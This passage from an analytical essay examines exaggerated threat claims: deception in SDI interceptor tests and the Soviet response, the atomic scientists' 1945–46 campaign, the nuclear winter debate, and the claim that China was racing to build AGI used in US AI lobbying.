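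GAO thought it reasonable to make the target brighter, because engineers were unsure how well the sensor would perform. First demonstrations are often made easier than the real task. But the Army had described the target as representative of a Soviet warhead, and the extra infrared visibility made it less so. The test showed that an interceptor could steer itself into a target its sensor could detect, which was a considerable achievement. It was much weaker evidence that the same sensor would find a real warhead in an attack, and as late as August 1993 the Pentagon was testing whether an interceptor could tell a warhead from a decoy. GAO's conclusion that nobody had misrepresented the performance is fair about the collision but rather generous about the omission.

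### How a deception aimed at Moscow could mislead Congress

The Pentagon would have found it difficult to deceive only Moscow, because Soviet officials could follow American newspapers and public hearings. If it announced a hit to the world, it could not openly tell Congress that the interceptor had missed. It could have told selected members in secret, but GAO found that the Pentagon never informed Congress of the plan. One officer told the New York Times that the programme "wasn't designed to deceive Congress" and that others had used it improperly.

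The plan never produced a false hit, so none was reported to Congress. But if either of the first two interceptors had flown a little closer to its target, legislators deciding how much to spend on missile defence would probably have heard of a success that had not happened. The secrecy did harm even without a faked hit. When the allegations appeared, Senator David Pryor warned the defence secretary that confidence in the department's test results could become "non-existent".

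SDI's managers also overstated results when there was no plan to fool the Soviet Union. In 1992, GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative* examined seven later interceptor tests, five of which the programme had claimed as successes. It found that officials had described some results inaccurately in four of the seven. In one case, the Army command had wrongly claimed that the flight showed that a shroud protecting the sensor's window was effective. The programme's need for money from Congress is enough to explain claims like these.

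### Whether missile defence changed Soviet policy

Robert McFarlane, who had been Reagan's national security adviser, answered the 1993 allegations by arguing that SDI had pushed the Soviet Union into accepting arms reductions. He quoted Vladimir Lukin, a former chairman of the Soviet parliament's foreign relations committee, as telling him: "You accelerated our catastrophe by about five years." McFarlane had asked Lukin about American security policy in general as well as SDI. He was also defending his own work, since he had drafted the missile defence passage of Reagan's speech, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *They Called It Star Wars*. Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, believes that it played some part in ending the Cold War, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*. The four unnamed officials claimed only that the deception had helped persuade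 the Soviet Union to spend tens of billions of dollars on a response.

For years hardly anyone could check such claims against Soviet records. Most histories of SDI relied on American sources, a weakness that Physics Today's *The strategic offense initiative* describes. Then David Hoffman found the papers of Vitalii Kataev, an adviser to the Communist Party secretary responsible for the defence industry. Hoffman first wrote about them in his book *The Dead Hand*. The book also questioned SDI's role in ending the Cold War, as Podvig (2013) notes. Podvig later used the papers in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* to reconstruct the Soviet response in detail.

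Soviet leaders condemned Reagan's speech at once. A shield that could not stop a full Soviet attack might still stop the few missiles left after an American first strike, leaving the Soviet Union unable to retaliate. Yet Soviet leaders did not treat the programme as an emergency. In the third quarter of 1983 the commission that oversaw military industry held about 20 meetings, and Podvig could not link any of them to the programme. A group of experts under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov judged that even prototypes of lasers and other directed-energy weapons were unlikely before about 2000. Soviet engineers knew the difficulties from their own extensive laser programme for missile defence, which they had abandoned in 1978.

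The Soviet Union agreed in November 1984 to return to arms talks, and some Americans credited SDI for the decision. But Soviet negotiating positions had not changed significantly since 1983, and Soviet military planners did not specifically assess the effect of SDI until about 1985.

The largest Soviet response came in July 1985, when the leadership approved one group of projects for ground-based missile defence and another for space-based defences and anti-satellite weapons. It wanted the technology ready by 1995 in case it decided to deploy these systems. Most of the big projects already existed, and the second group included the Mir space station and virtually every Soviet launcher and satellite programme. Podvig thinks the defence industry bundled them together to secure its funding. Few of the new projects got beyond paper research, and he finds no evidence that the response substantially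 increased the burden on the Soviet economy, although SDI's supporters had hoped to provoke an expensive race. Soviet weapons designers, like the US Air Force during the missile gap, stood to gain if their government took the rival's programme seriously.

The Soviet Union also had its own showpiece, Skif-DM, a mock-up of a laser battle station. The 1985 decisions called for launching it early, with little working equipment, to demonstrate that Soviet industry could build such stations. By early 1987 the leadership cared more about an arms agreement, and officials cancelled the onboard experiments that resembled weapons tests. The spacecraft failed to reach orbit that May, and by September all work on its successor had stopped.

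The best evidence for the view that SDI gave Washington leverage comes from the Reykjavik summit of October 1986. A month earlier, the programme had intercepted a target in space in the Delta 180 test, which was meant partly to influence public perceptions of SDI, according to The Space Review. At the summit the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, offered far-reaching cuts in offensive weapons on condition that Reagan limit missile defence, and withdrew the offer when Reagan refused. Soviet leaders would hardly have set that condition if they had thought the programme harmless. But because Reagan would not trade the programme away, any leverage it gave him did not secure the cuts.

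Podvig goes further, arguing that the Soviet Union wanted reductions anyway and saw SDI as an obstacle to them. He finds no sign that it ever considered trading its strategic forces for limits on the programme. Reykjavik is harder to reconcile with this than he allows, since the Soviet offer of cuts was conditional on limits to SDI, which looks very much like a trade. His reading depends on the evidence that Soviet leaders wanted the cuts for their own sake.

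Later events favour his view. Two days after the summit the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, called for faster work on countermeasures, and by July 1987 the military and the defence industry had detailed plans. Most used proven technology and were relatively cheap. Engines could burn for a shorter time, leaving the defence less time to attack a rising missile, and a missile's body could rotate so that a laser would not keep heating the same spot. One design gave the heavy SS-18 missile eight separate second stages, which would have given the defence many targets early in the flight. Anti-satellite weapons would attack the American system directly.

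The Soviet Union never put the missile countermeasures into service, mainly because they were meant to defeat a shield that the United States might not build. But having them planned gave Soviet leaders the confidence to proceed with arms reductions. At the Washington summit in December 1987, the leaders effectively dropped their objections to SDI and signed the treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles. They made that concession after they had become less worried about missile defence, but under the leverage argument they should have made it when they were most worried. Podvig concludes that SDI held up disarmament and encouraged the Soviet Union to develop missiles better able to get through a defence.

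Kataev's papers are stronger evidence of what the Soviet government ordered than of what Gorbachev privately feared, so they cannot rule out some psychological effect. They give even less support to the idea that faked tests could have changed Soviet policy. Soviet planners worried mainly about weapons in space, while the Army's interceptor took off from an island and rammed its target. Even after the genuine hit of June 1984, the Soviet negotiating position had not changed significantly when the two governments agreed to resume talks five months later.

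## Scientists' warnings and nuclear treaties: 1945–1946 and nuclear winter

Khrushchev and the Pentagon each wanted a rival to fear their weapons. Scientists who campaign for arms control have a different reason to exaggerate, because a treaty looks more attractive if a war would ruin both sides. American scientists have twice tried to frighten governments into a nuclear agreement, first in 1945 and 1946 over the atomic bomb itself, and again from 1983 over "nuclear winter", the cold and dark that might follow if smoke from burning cities blocked the sun. These campaigns are the closest parallels in nuclear policy to today's campaign for limits on AI.

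### The atomic scientists and the Baruch Plan

Many of the scientists who had built the bomb wanted an international body to control it. They argued that the United States could not keep the science secret, that no defence would stop the weapon, and that without international control there would be an arms race and probably a war. Some openly tried to frighten people. In January 1946 the chemist Harold Urey, a Nobel laureate who had worked on the bomb, told readers of Collier's magazine, "I write this to frighten you." He added that he was frightened himself. Two months later a group of leading scientists published a book of essays called One World or None.

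The scientists were right that the American nuclear monopoly would be short. In June 1945 a committee under the physicist James Franck warned the government that secrecy could not protect the country for more than a few years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build a bomb. It tested one in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), drawing on work by Toby Ord, reports that Soviet spies had helped by getting around the project's security. The scientists' claim that there was no defence against atomic weapons has also held up fairly well, as the troubles of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) suggest.

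The choice in the book's title has not held up. No world authority took control of the bomb, and an arms race followed, but the nuclear powers have avoided a nuclear war for eight decades, perhaps only by luck. The scientists had no evidence that only two outcomes were possible, so the slogan was an exaggeration even if the danger behind it was real.

The fear did briefly make radical ideas respectable. Hatz cites a study by Zaidi and Dafoe, which finds that between 1944 and 1951 governments seriously considered proposals that would normally have seemed naive. An official American study, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, proposed an international organisation that would control the raw materials and have a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of this proposal to the United Nations in June 1946. Under his plan, the United States would keep its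 bombs until the controls were working, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan had effectively failed by the end of the year.

Zaidi and Dafoe blame the plan's failure on growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and political manoeuvring in Washington. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz also reviews, conclude that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Neither explanation requires anyone to have doubted the danger. Soviet leaders took the bomb seriously enough to be building one, and a vivid account of what a weapon can do can also give a government a reason to want it. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the later Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and each stood to gain from keeping the bomb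 from other countries.

### The model of 1983

For decades, studies of nuclear war mostly ignored smoke. In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks estimated how much sunlight the smoke would block if a war set fire to a million square kilometres of forest, according to Physics Today. They did not calculate the effect on temperatures.

Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and the astronomer Carl Sagan wrote the nuclear winter paper often called TTAPS, after their initials. Some of the group had studied dust in the atmosphere of Mars. In *Nuclear Winter*, an article for the popular magazine Parade, Sagan (1983) explained that the group had also calculated the cooling caused by volcanic dust on Earth, and that their results agreed well with measurements.

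The group began by imagining a war and specifying the number of explosions, their power, their height and their targets. They estimated the area that would burn, the amount of fuel per square centimetre and the share of that fuel that would rise as smoke. They then added the dust that explosions at ground level would throw up, and worked out how quickly the particles would clump together, fall or wash out in rain. Finally, they calculated how much sunlight the remaining particles would absorb. When black soot high in the atmosphere absorbs sunlight, it warms the air around it and leaves the ground below cold.

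The model was one-dimensional, so particles could move up and down but not sideways. It had no winds to carry smoke away or bring warm air in from the sea. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, later reported that such models are extremely useful for testing how much a result depends on its assumptions. These models are much less suited to forecasting the weather in a particular country.

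The original paper, *Nuclear Winter* (Turco, Toon and colleagues, 1983), modeled a baseline war of 10,400 explosions totaling 5,000 megatons, equal to 5 billion tons of TNT. Land temperatures in the model fell to about −20°C after a month and were still below normal after 300 days, according to *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024), a review for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. *Nuclear Winter* described its results as "necessarily imprecise" but the likely effects as serious.

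The most surprising result came from a much smaller attack, in which 1,000 explosions totalling only 100 megatons, less than 1 per cent of the world's strategic arsenal, hit the centres of 100 cities. Average daylight in the Northern Hemisphere fell to a few per cent of normal, as in the baseline. Even the mildest of the five published cases temporarily cooled the land by about 10°C, roughly as much as an ice age, though temperatures returned almost to normal within 300 days of the 100-megaton attack.

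That result relied on a generous assumption about smoke. Both cases assumed that 100,000 tonnes of material would burn in each square kilometre of burning city centre, but the share that rose as smoke was 1.1 per cent (1,100 tonnes) in the baseline and 3.3 per cent (3,300 tonnes) in the 100-megaton case. The claim that a small war would be enough therefore depended on the choice of targets and on how city fires burn, which nobody could measure directly.

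### Sagan's argument for cutting the arsenals

In the Foreign Affairs article *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, Sagan (1983) estimated that somewhere between 500 and 2,000 warheads would be enough to trigger a nuclear winter. The United States and the Soviet Union then had about 18,000 strategic warheads. Sagan himself called for a cut of more than 90 per cent, so that no accident or act of madness could cause a nuclear winter.

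Most of his argument depended on the threshold. A convincing first strike would need at least 2,200 warheads, so it could ruin the attacker's own climate even if the victim never fired back. Missile defence would not help, because even optimists expected 5 to 30 per cent of missiles to get through, and 5 per cent of 18,000 is 900. Shelters in the warring countries would not protect India, Brazil or Nigeria, which could collapse even if no bombs fell on them.

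But the threshold was the weakest of Sagan's numbers. Elsewhere in the article, he put it at a few hundred explosions over cities, or 2,000 to 3,000 powerful ones at ground level on targets such as missile silos. The two cases involve different physical processes, and the attacker's choice of targets would determine which mattered. Sagan called the threshold very rough, then argued that prudent governments should plan for the worst case by assuming a value below the bottom of his range.

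He also acknowledged two uncertainties in the model. Winds might reduce the cooling by some 30 per cent, for example from 40°C to 30°C, and smoke might stay up longer than the group had calculated. He left both effects out of the rest of the article. He quoted a group of biologists who said only that extinction "cannot be excluded".

Sagan was less careful about how settled the science was. He told his readers that there appeared to be "no significant disagreement in the conclusions" and that they led to an "apparently inescapable" policy. He could point to half a dozen supporting calculations and a meeting of almost 100 scientists that April. But this was a lot of confidence to place in a first estimate from a model without winds, especially in an article that began by saying that apocalyptic predictions need higher standards of evidence than others.

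### The case against nuclear winter

Critics complained first about the publicity. The group announced its findings at a conference in Washington on 31 October 1983, but Science did not publish the paper until 23 December. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) describes the promotion between those dates and quotes Porter, who was involved. He thought the American invasion of Grenada had helped, because reporters came back short of news and needed another story.

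The paper was already in press by then, and many scientists had examined the work in April. But the public heard the conclusions more than seven weeks before most scientists could read the published calculations. George Rathjens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whom Sagan had thanked for discussing or reviewing his article, called nuclear winter the worst misrepresentation of science to the public he could remember. The climatologist Kerry Emanuel wrote in Nature in 1986 that the subject had become "notorious for its lack of scientific integrity". *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a post on a sceptical blog, reproduces both remarks.

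The main scientific challenge was *Nuclear winter reappraised* (Thompson and Schneider, 1986). It used three-dimensional models, in which winds spread the smoke unevenly and the oceans released stored heat. These models showed much milder cooling, closer to a sudden autumn than a deep winter, and Thompson and Schneider judged the most apocalyptic conclusions of 1983 very improbable. They did not call the effects harmless, since crops can fail even when summer temperatures stay above freezing.

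Some opponents went much further. Seitz (1986) declared the theory dead in a Wall Street Journal article, *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'*, and used Sagan's line about standards of evidence as an epigraph. Calling the theory dead was also an exaggeration. Scouras and colleagues count 11 full studies in the eight years after the 1983 paper, from the United States, the Soviet Union, Germany and Australia. Many found smaller effects than TTAPS had, but most still found serious global effects.

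The original five (Turco, Toon and colleagues) published their own reassessment, *Climate and Smoke*, in January 1990. It estimated that a full-scale war would probably cool land in the northern mid-latitudes by an average of 10 to 20°C in midsummer, and by up to 35°C in places. They described the changes since 1983 as relatively minor, but some of their inputs had changed a lot. Estimates of some fuels, such as timber in buildings, had fallen to between a third and a half of the earliest figures. The estimated share of burned material that became soot had risen five- or sixfold. They now expected rain to remove at most a quarter of the soot straight away, whereas they had once assumed it would remove a quarter to a half of the smoke.

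These revisions largely cancelled out. The result may have been robust, or the group may have been partly lucky in 1983. Because the group was assessing its own theory, the independent studies with similar results are better evidence than its claim that little had changed.

A year later Sagan made a forecast that failed. Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 Kuwaiti oil wells in early 1991, and he warned that the smoke might rise high enough to damage harvests in South Asia. The smoke darkened and cooled the Gulf region, but little of it reached the stratosphere, the stable layer of air above the weather. doc.surf's *Nuclear winter*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, presents this failure as the start of a research gap of more than a decade.

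The dates do not fit that account very well. Output had already fallen to one or two papers a year by 1987, and it stopped completely only in 1994, after the Cold War had ended. The oil fires also did not closely resemble the fires in the theory, because they were separate blazes in a desert rather than a burning city with a single powerful updraft. They did show that black smoke heated by the sun does not always rise to the stratosphere, and many of the models depend on that rise. But the fires were stronger evidence that Sagan was too confident than that nuclear winter was impossible.

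### What the models have found since 2007

Research resumed in 2007, when Toon, Alan Robock and their colleagues used better climate models to study a smaller war, between India and Pakistan. They found that little more than one megaton of explosives, used on cities, could cool the planet by 1.25°C for years and cut rainfall by 10 per cent. They also repeated the old superpower scenario with up to 150 million tonnes of smoke. In that simulation, temperatures fell by 7 to 8°C for years and were still 4°C below normal after a decade. A different climate model gave consistent results in 2019.

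| Estimate | War | What the figure measures | Cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | US–Soviet, 5,000 megatons | Northern land away from the coasts | 30–40°C |
| 1990 | US–Soviet, full scale | Northern mid-latitude land in midsummer | 10–20°C |
| 2007 | US–Russian, large | World average | 7–8°C |
| 2007 | India–Pakistan | World average | 1.25°C |

The bottom two rows include the oceans, which cool much less than land. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* contrasts Robock's single-digit figure, which is an average for the planet, with the −25°C once forecast for the middle of a continent. The predicted cooling has shrunk by less than this comparison suggests. The newer models also predict that the cold would last for years, whereas Sagan expected a recovery within months to a few years.

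The main dispute now is over how much soot would reach the stratosphere, where it can last for years. Soot in the lower atmosphere usually washes out within days or weeks. For the war between India and Pakistan, a study by Mills and colleagues found a global cooling of 1.1°C in the first year, growing to 1.6°C after five. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, ran the same scenario through the same climate model, and none of its simulations produced a nuclear winter.

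The two groups disagreed about the fires. Earlier studies had often estimated fuel from population density and assumed that each bomb would burn 13 square kilometres, as at Hiroshima. The Los Alamos team surveyed combustible material and simulated the fire itself, which produced much less high-rising smoke. Robock, Toon and a colleague replied that the simulated fire was not typical of what would happen in a densely populated Indian or Pakistani city. With enough fuel and little wind, fires can merge into a firestorm, which sends smoke up much more forcefully.

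Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, also a weapons laboratory, tried to settle the matter in 2020. In its simulations, the smoke rose higher than in earlier studies and the climate changed more than Los Alamos had found, but the effects did not last as long as in the study by Mills and colleagues.

In 2021 Congress ordered a new review. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) included no modelling of its own. The committee found that many older studies had assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than countries now have. It also found that a country at war would more likely use about half its arsenal than all of it. The largest of its four suggested scenarios has 2,000 warheads, the top of Sagan's range for the threshold. Uncertainty builds up at every step from the explosion to the harvest, and the committee thought it was particularly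 large for fires and their smoke, and for how people would respond. The committee wanted different groups to run their models on the same inputs, as climate scientists already do for global warming.

Ross (2025) reports in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that most studies find a large amount of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the whole planet substantially. The committee mostly avoided taking a side on whether the soot would get there. A United Nations panel expects to publish its own study in 2027.

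### Whether the warning changed policy

Congress held several hearings on nuclear winter, made the Defense Department report on it in 1985 and again in 1986, and called for joint studies with the Soviet Union. But officials tended to see it as support for what they already believed. The Pentagon concluded that it strengthened the case for deterrence, and warned against relying on fear of nuclear winter to restrain Soviet leaders. Reagan used it to justify SDI, which Sagan had argued would not prevent a nuclear winter.

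Soviet officials said that science had proved nuclear winter, and used it to argue against American ideas of a limited nuclear war. Sagan thanked Soviet scientists for independent confirmation. The Pentagon thought the Soviets were repeating American analysis back to Americans and using it for propaganda. Leon Gouré, a political scientist, told Congress in 1984 that he saw no public sign that the idea of nuclear winter had affected Soviet strategy or civil defence.

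The best evidence on the other side is Gorbachev's statement, in a 2000 interview, that the models had been a great stimulus to act. He may well have meant it, but he was looking back after more than a decade, and Soviet leaders had other reasons to want arms reductions. Scouras and colleagues find no definitive evidence that nuclear winter had a significant effect on the cuts of the late 1980s. No treaty has since brought the American and Russian arsenals below Sagan's threshold.

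Much later, the research did help to win one agreement, the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. According to Ross, the prospect of severe climate disruption was an important part of the reasoning behind it. No country with nuclear weapons has joined the treaty. The argument appealed most to countries that had no nuclear weapons to give up but would suffer from wars between other countries.

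### Advocacy and evidence

Edward Teller, who had helped to found Livermore, called Sagan a "propagandizer". He argued only that there was too much uncertainty to know whether a nuclear war would cool the climate, and did not directly deny that it might. Teller's laboratory stood to gain from the arms build-up that Sagan opposed. Ross sees the same division today between university scientists, who find severe effects, and scientists at weapons laboratories, who doubt them.

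Both sides have interests, though. Disarmament groups, including Swedish Physicians against Nuclear Weapons, paid for some of the recent research, and Robock and Toon have called for abolishing nuclear weapons. The Livermore study also fits the division poorly, because it found larger effects than Los Alamos had.

Sagan's advocacy probably reduced support for the theory. Scouras and colleagues name the mixture of science and politics as one reason governments lost interest, though they give more weight to the end of the Cold War. Sagan exaggerated how certain and how widely accepted the findings were, but he did not invent the danger, and he published enough about the model for others to find its faults. Someone who rejected the warning in 1986 because Sagan was a campaigner, or because his estimates were already being lowered, would have dismissed a risk that the National Academies still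 took seriously in 2025.

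## The claim that China was racing to build AGI

The claim that China is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work, has come mostly from Americans, whereas during the missile gap Americans were reacting to Soviet boasts. Companies, investors and officials have used the claim to seek government money, to restrict sales of computer chips to China, to argue against those restrictions and to oppose safety laws. Some of them clearly believe it, and parts of it are true.

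### What Altman told intelligence officials

The most serious accusation of exaggeration concerns Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reported on a long investigation of him by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, published in The New Yorker in April 2026. The blogger thezvi quotes its passage about China in *OpenAI #16*. According to the passage, Altman told US intelligence officials in the summer of 2017 that China had launched an "A.G.I. Manhattan Project", a reference to the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep pace. When the officials pressed him for evidence, he replied, "I've heard things." He repeated the claim at several later meetings, and after one of them he promised to send evidence to an official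 but never did.

According to the magazine, Altman replied that he "does not recall describing Beijing's efforts in exactly this way", which does not rule out that he said something similar. A few days after the article appeared, and after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his house, he published a statement calling the article "incendiary". He later called that a bad choice of word, according to The Decoder. In the passages of the statement quoted in TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*, he apologises for mistakes and discusses his disputes with Elon Musk and a former OpenAI board, but does not mention China.

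An official who looked into the claim concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Other outlets reported stronger versions of this. Landymore, in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan to Pit World*, writes that the official concluded Altman had made it all up, but Altman could have used a rumour as a sales pitch without inventing it. Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, reports that intelligence agencies found no evidence of the Chinese programme, a broader finding than one official's opinion.

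The account concerns private meetings almost nine years earlier, and the official is unnamed, so the exact words may be wrong. If it is broadly right, Altman exaggerated, because he presented a national crash programme as a fact and could offer only hearsay when asked. That would be an exaggeration even if China had secretly been running such a programme. He may have believed what he had heard, so he was not necessarily lying. The rumour may have grown out of a plan that China's government published in 2017 to become a world leader in AI by 2030. But if that plan was all Altman meant, he could have named it when the officials asked for evidence.

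The comparison with the Manhattan Project was also older than the claim about China. Marantz said on WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI* that Altman had emailed Musk in May 2015 to propose a Manhattan Project for AI. According to Marantz, Google stood in for the Nazis in this analogy when the context was corporate competition, and China did when it was national security. This suggests that Altman already had the argument and chose the rival to suit his audience, though it does not show that either rival was harmless.

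OpenAI was also discussing how to profit from rivalry between governments. Its co-founder Greg Brockman reportedly suggested playing governments such as China's and Russia's against each other, possibly by having them bid for its technology. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described the aim as a prisoner's dilemma in which every nation would have to fund the company because refusing would be dangerous. OpenAI called this description "ridiculous" and said people had only discussed ways to encourage cooperation between nations, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders against*. Clark's account calls for some caution because he now works for a competitor, Anthropic, but the magazine says it also reviewed documents from the time. It reports that OpenAI dropped the idea only after employees talked about quitting.

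Intelligence officials were a poor audience for an invented claim about China, because they could look for the supposed programme themselves, and at least one did. Legislators or the public would have found the claim much harder to check.

### How the story spread

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the broader claim of an AI race with China from 2017 onward, drawing on a forthcoming academic paper that its author co-wrote. The author believes that this claim damages international cooperation, and discloses that Transformer's main funder, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded some of the think tanks that shaped American chip policy. The article is therefore an argument by an interested party, though it is fairly critical of people and groups close to its own funder.

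Companies soon found the argument useful against regulation. When the Senate questioned Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, in 2018 after a scandal over the misuse of its users' data, he warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would cause the country to fall behind Chinese competitors. Defence contractors cited China to argue for more military spending. Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022, and the Pentagon's request for AI money rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. This doesn't show that the warnings led to the funding, since the Pentagon had its own reasons to want AI.

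In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal commission led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, gave the argument official backing. It warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It called for the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI and work more closely with AI companies, and for more research funding and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. Many of the commissioners came from the industry that would receive the money. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed broad limits on China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them.

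At first the story was mostly about AI in general. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a more specific version became popular among Washington policymakers, in which AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever built it first. All three claims must hold to justify treating the contest as a race with a finish line. If AGI arrives gradually, or a rival can match it a year later, coming second may be a disadvantage without being decisive.

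Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued the new version most forcefully in an essay of June 2024. He predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would recognise the importance of AGI, and wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake". He wanted the United States to spend a trillion dollars on computing and energy. He soon started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. It now manages more than $1.5 billion, according to Transformer. He profits if investors accept his argument, but he has also staked his career on it, which is some evidence that he believes it.

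Later in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended that the United States start a Manhattan Project for AGI. Altman had reportedly told officials in 2017 that China had such a project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how an American project might work, presents the recommendation as part of growing demand for the government to secure advanced AI research, and credits Aschenbrenner with bringing the idea into the mainstream.

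### Opposite demands

People who agreed that the United States had to beat China disagreed about almost everything else. The table lists some of their demands, as Transformer describes them.

| Who | Claim about China | Demand |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | It could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first | Tighter controls on chip exports |
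| Nvidia, the chip designer | America wins by sharing its technology with the world | Looser controls on chip exports |
| Campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, 2024 | A Californian safety bill would let China take the lead | Reject the bill |
| American Edge Project, funded by Meta, 2025 | A patchwork of state laws would let China surge ahead | Avoid separate state rules |
| OpenAI, 2025 | American AI must prevail over "CCP-built" AI | Faster data centre construction, more government use of AI, looser copyright rules |

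Either position on chips can be consistent, depending on how near AGI is. If it is near and the first country to build it will dominate, chips are the obvious thing to withhold, because the leading method of building advanced AI uses enormous numbers of them. If AGI is not near, the contest looks more like competition for market share, and a country may do better by having everyone depend on its products. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, took the second view. He said winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". His colleague Sriram Krishnan went further and called the idea of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong". By 2025, then, some of the officials who talked most about a race did not hold the belief that had justified the chip controls, that AGI was near and would bring dominance to whoever built it first.

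Each company's position fits its business interests. Nvidia sells chips and loses customers when the government restricts exports. Anthropic sells access to its models, so chip controls do it little harm and hold back possible competitors. These interests don't make either company insincere. NonZero Newsletter criticizes both OpenAI and Anthropic for using China in their lobbying, but judges Amodei's hostility to the Chinese government more genuinely ideological and less opportunistic than Altman's.

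The argument against regulation also has to show that regulation would give China the lead. The Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required AI companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. This would have given China the lead only if testing had slowed American companies by more than their advantage over Chinese ones, or had driven the work elsewhere. The campaign against the bill warned on its website that it would "let China take the lead on AI", but gave no estimate to support this. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, but that is not evidence that the warning about China persuaded him.

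OpenAI used the argument most widely in its 2025 submission to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The document mentions China more than 30 times, and the publication Transformer found that every policy proposal in it refers to China. Some of the connections are reasonable, since data centres affect how much AI a country can build, and access to training data might too. But when a company gives the same reason for everything it wants, readers learn little about which proposals that reason supports. A useful submission would have said which proposals mattered most to the competition with China and which OpenAI would want regardless of China.

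The Action Plan, published that summer, set the goal of "global dominance" and called for removing regulatory barriers. Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz have since helped to launch an election fund that raised more than $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

### What China appears to want

If China's government were racing to build AGI, one might expect its main plans to mention it. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national plan for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The initiative promotes the use of AI across many industries, and its most urgent aims are to strengthen the economy and cope with an ageing population. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, does say that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". This shows official interest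 in AGI, but the wording is cautious for a country said to have been racing to build it since 2017.

The translation is also uncertain, because the Chinese term for AGI more literally means "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a technology with many uses more than a machine that surpasses people. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Countries compete over technologies like these, but they do not usually expect that the first country to adopt one will rule the others permanently.

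Most of the specialists Transformer interviewed read the evidence similarly. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace says the party has long asked how AI can serve its economic, political and social goals over the next five years. Graham Webster of Stanford University finds that the American idea of one laboratory reaching AGI and beginning a new era for humanity rarely appears in Chinese discussion. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) likewise concludes that Beijing puts long-term development first, and calls the race to AGI a powerful but misleading story.

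However, official plans are weak evidence about secret projects. The original Manhattan Project did not appear in any published American plan, so a Chinese one would be unlikely to appear in the AI+ Initiative. Governments' actions are harder to hide. The dominant American approach to AGI is scaling, which means training ever larger models with ever more computing power. Anyone trying this in secret would need a huge number of chips in one place and power stations to run them. Transformer reports no concerted effort by the Chinese government to centralise the country's computing power. American analysts reasoned similarly in 1960 about the Soviet missile sites they had failed to find.

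The argument works only against an American-style programme, one that scales up language models. Several leading Chinese scientists doubt that this approach will produce AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, thinks AGI will have to learn by interacting with the physical world, and so does Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. A programme built on their ideas might need fewer chips and more robots, and might look from outside like ordinary industrial policy. Some Chinese researchers do have AGI as an explicit goal, as the institute's name shows.

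The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all spoken of pursuing AGI. Transformer points out that these companies have spent far less than American ones, comparing the roughly $2 billion Zhipu has raised with the $13 billion Microsoft alone has invested in OpenAI. The comparison is a little unfair, because Zhipu is a young company and Alibaba can pay for research out of its own revenue. Still, American companies are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres, and Transformer describes nothing comparable in China.

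### What a small gap in capability would show

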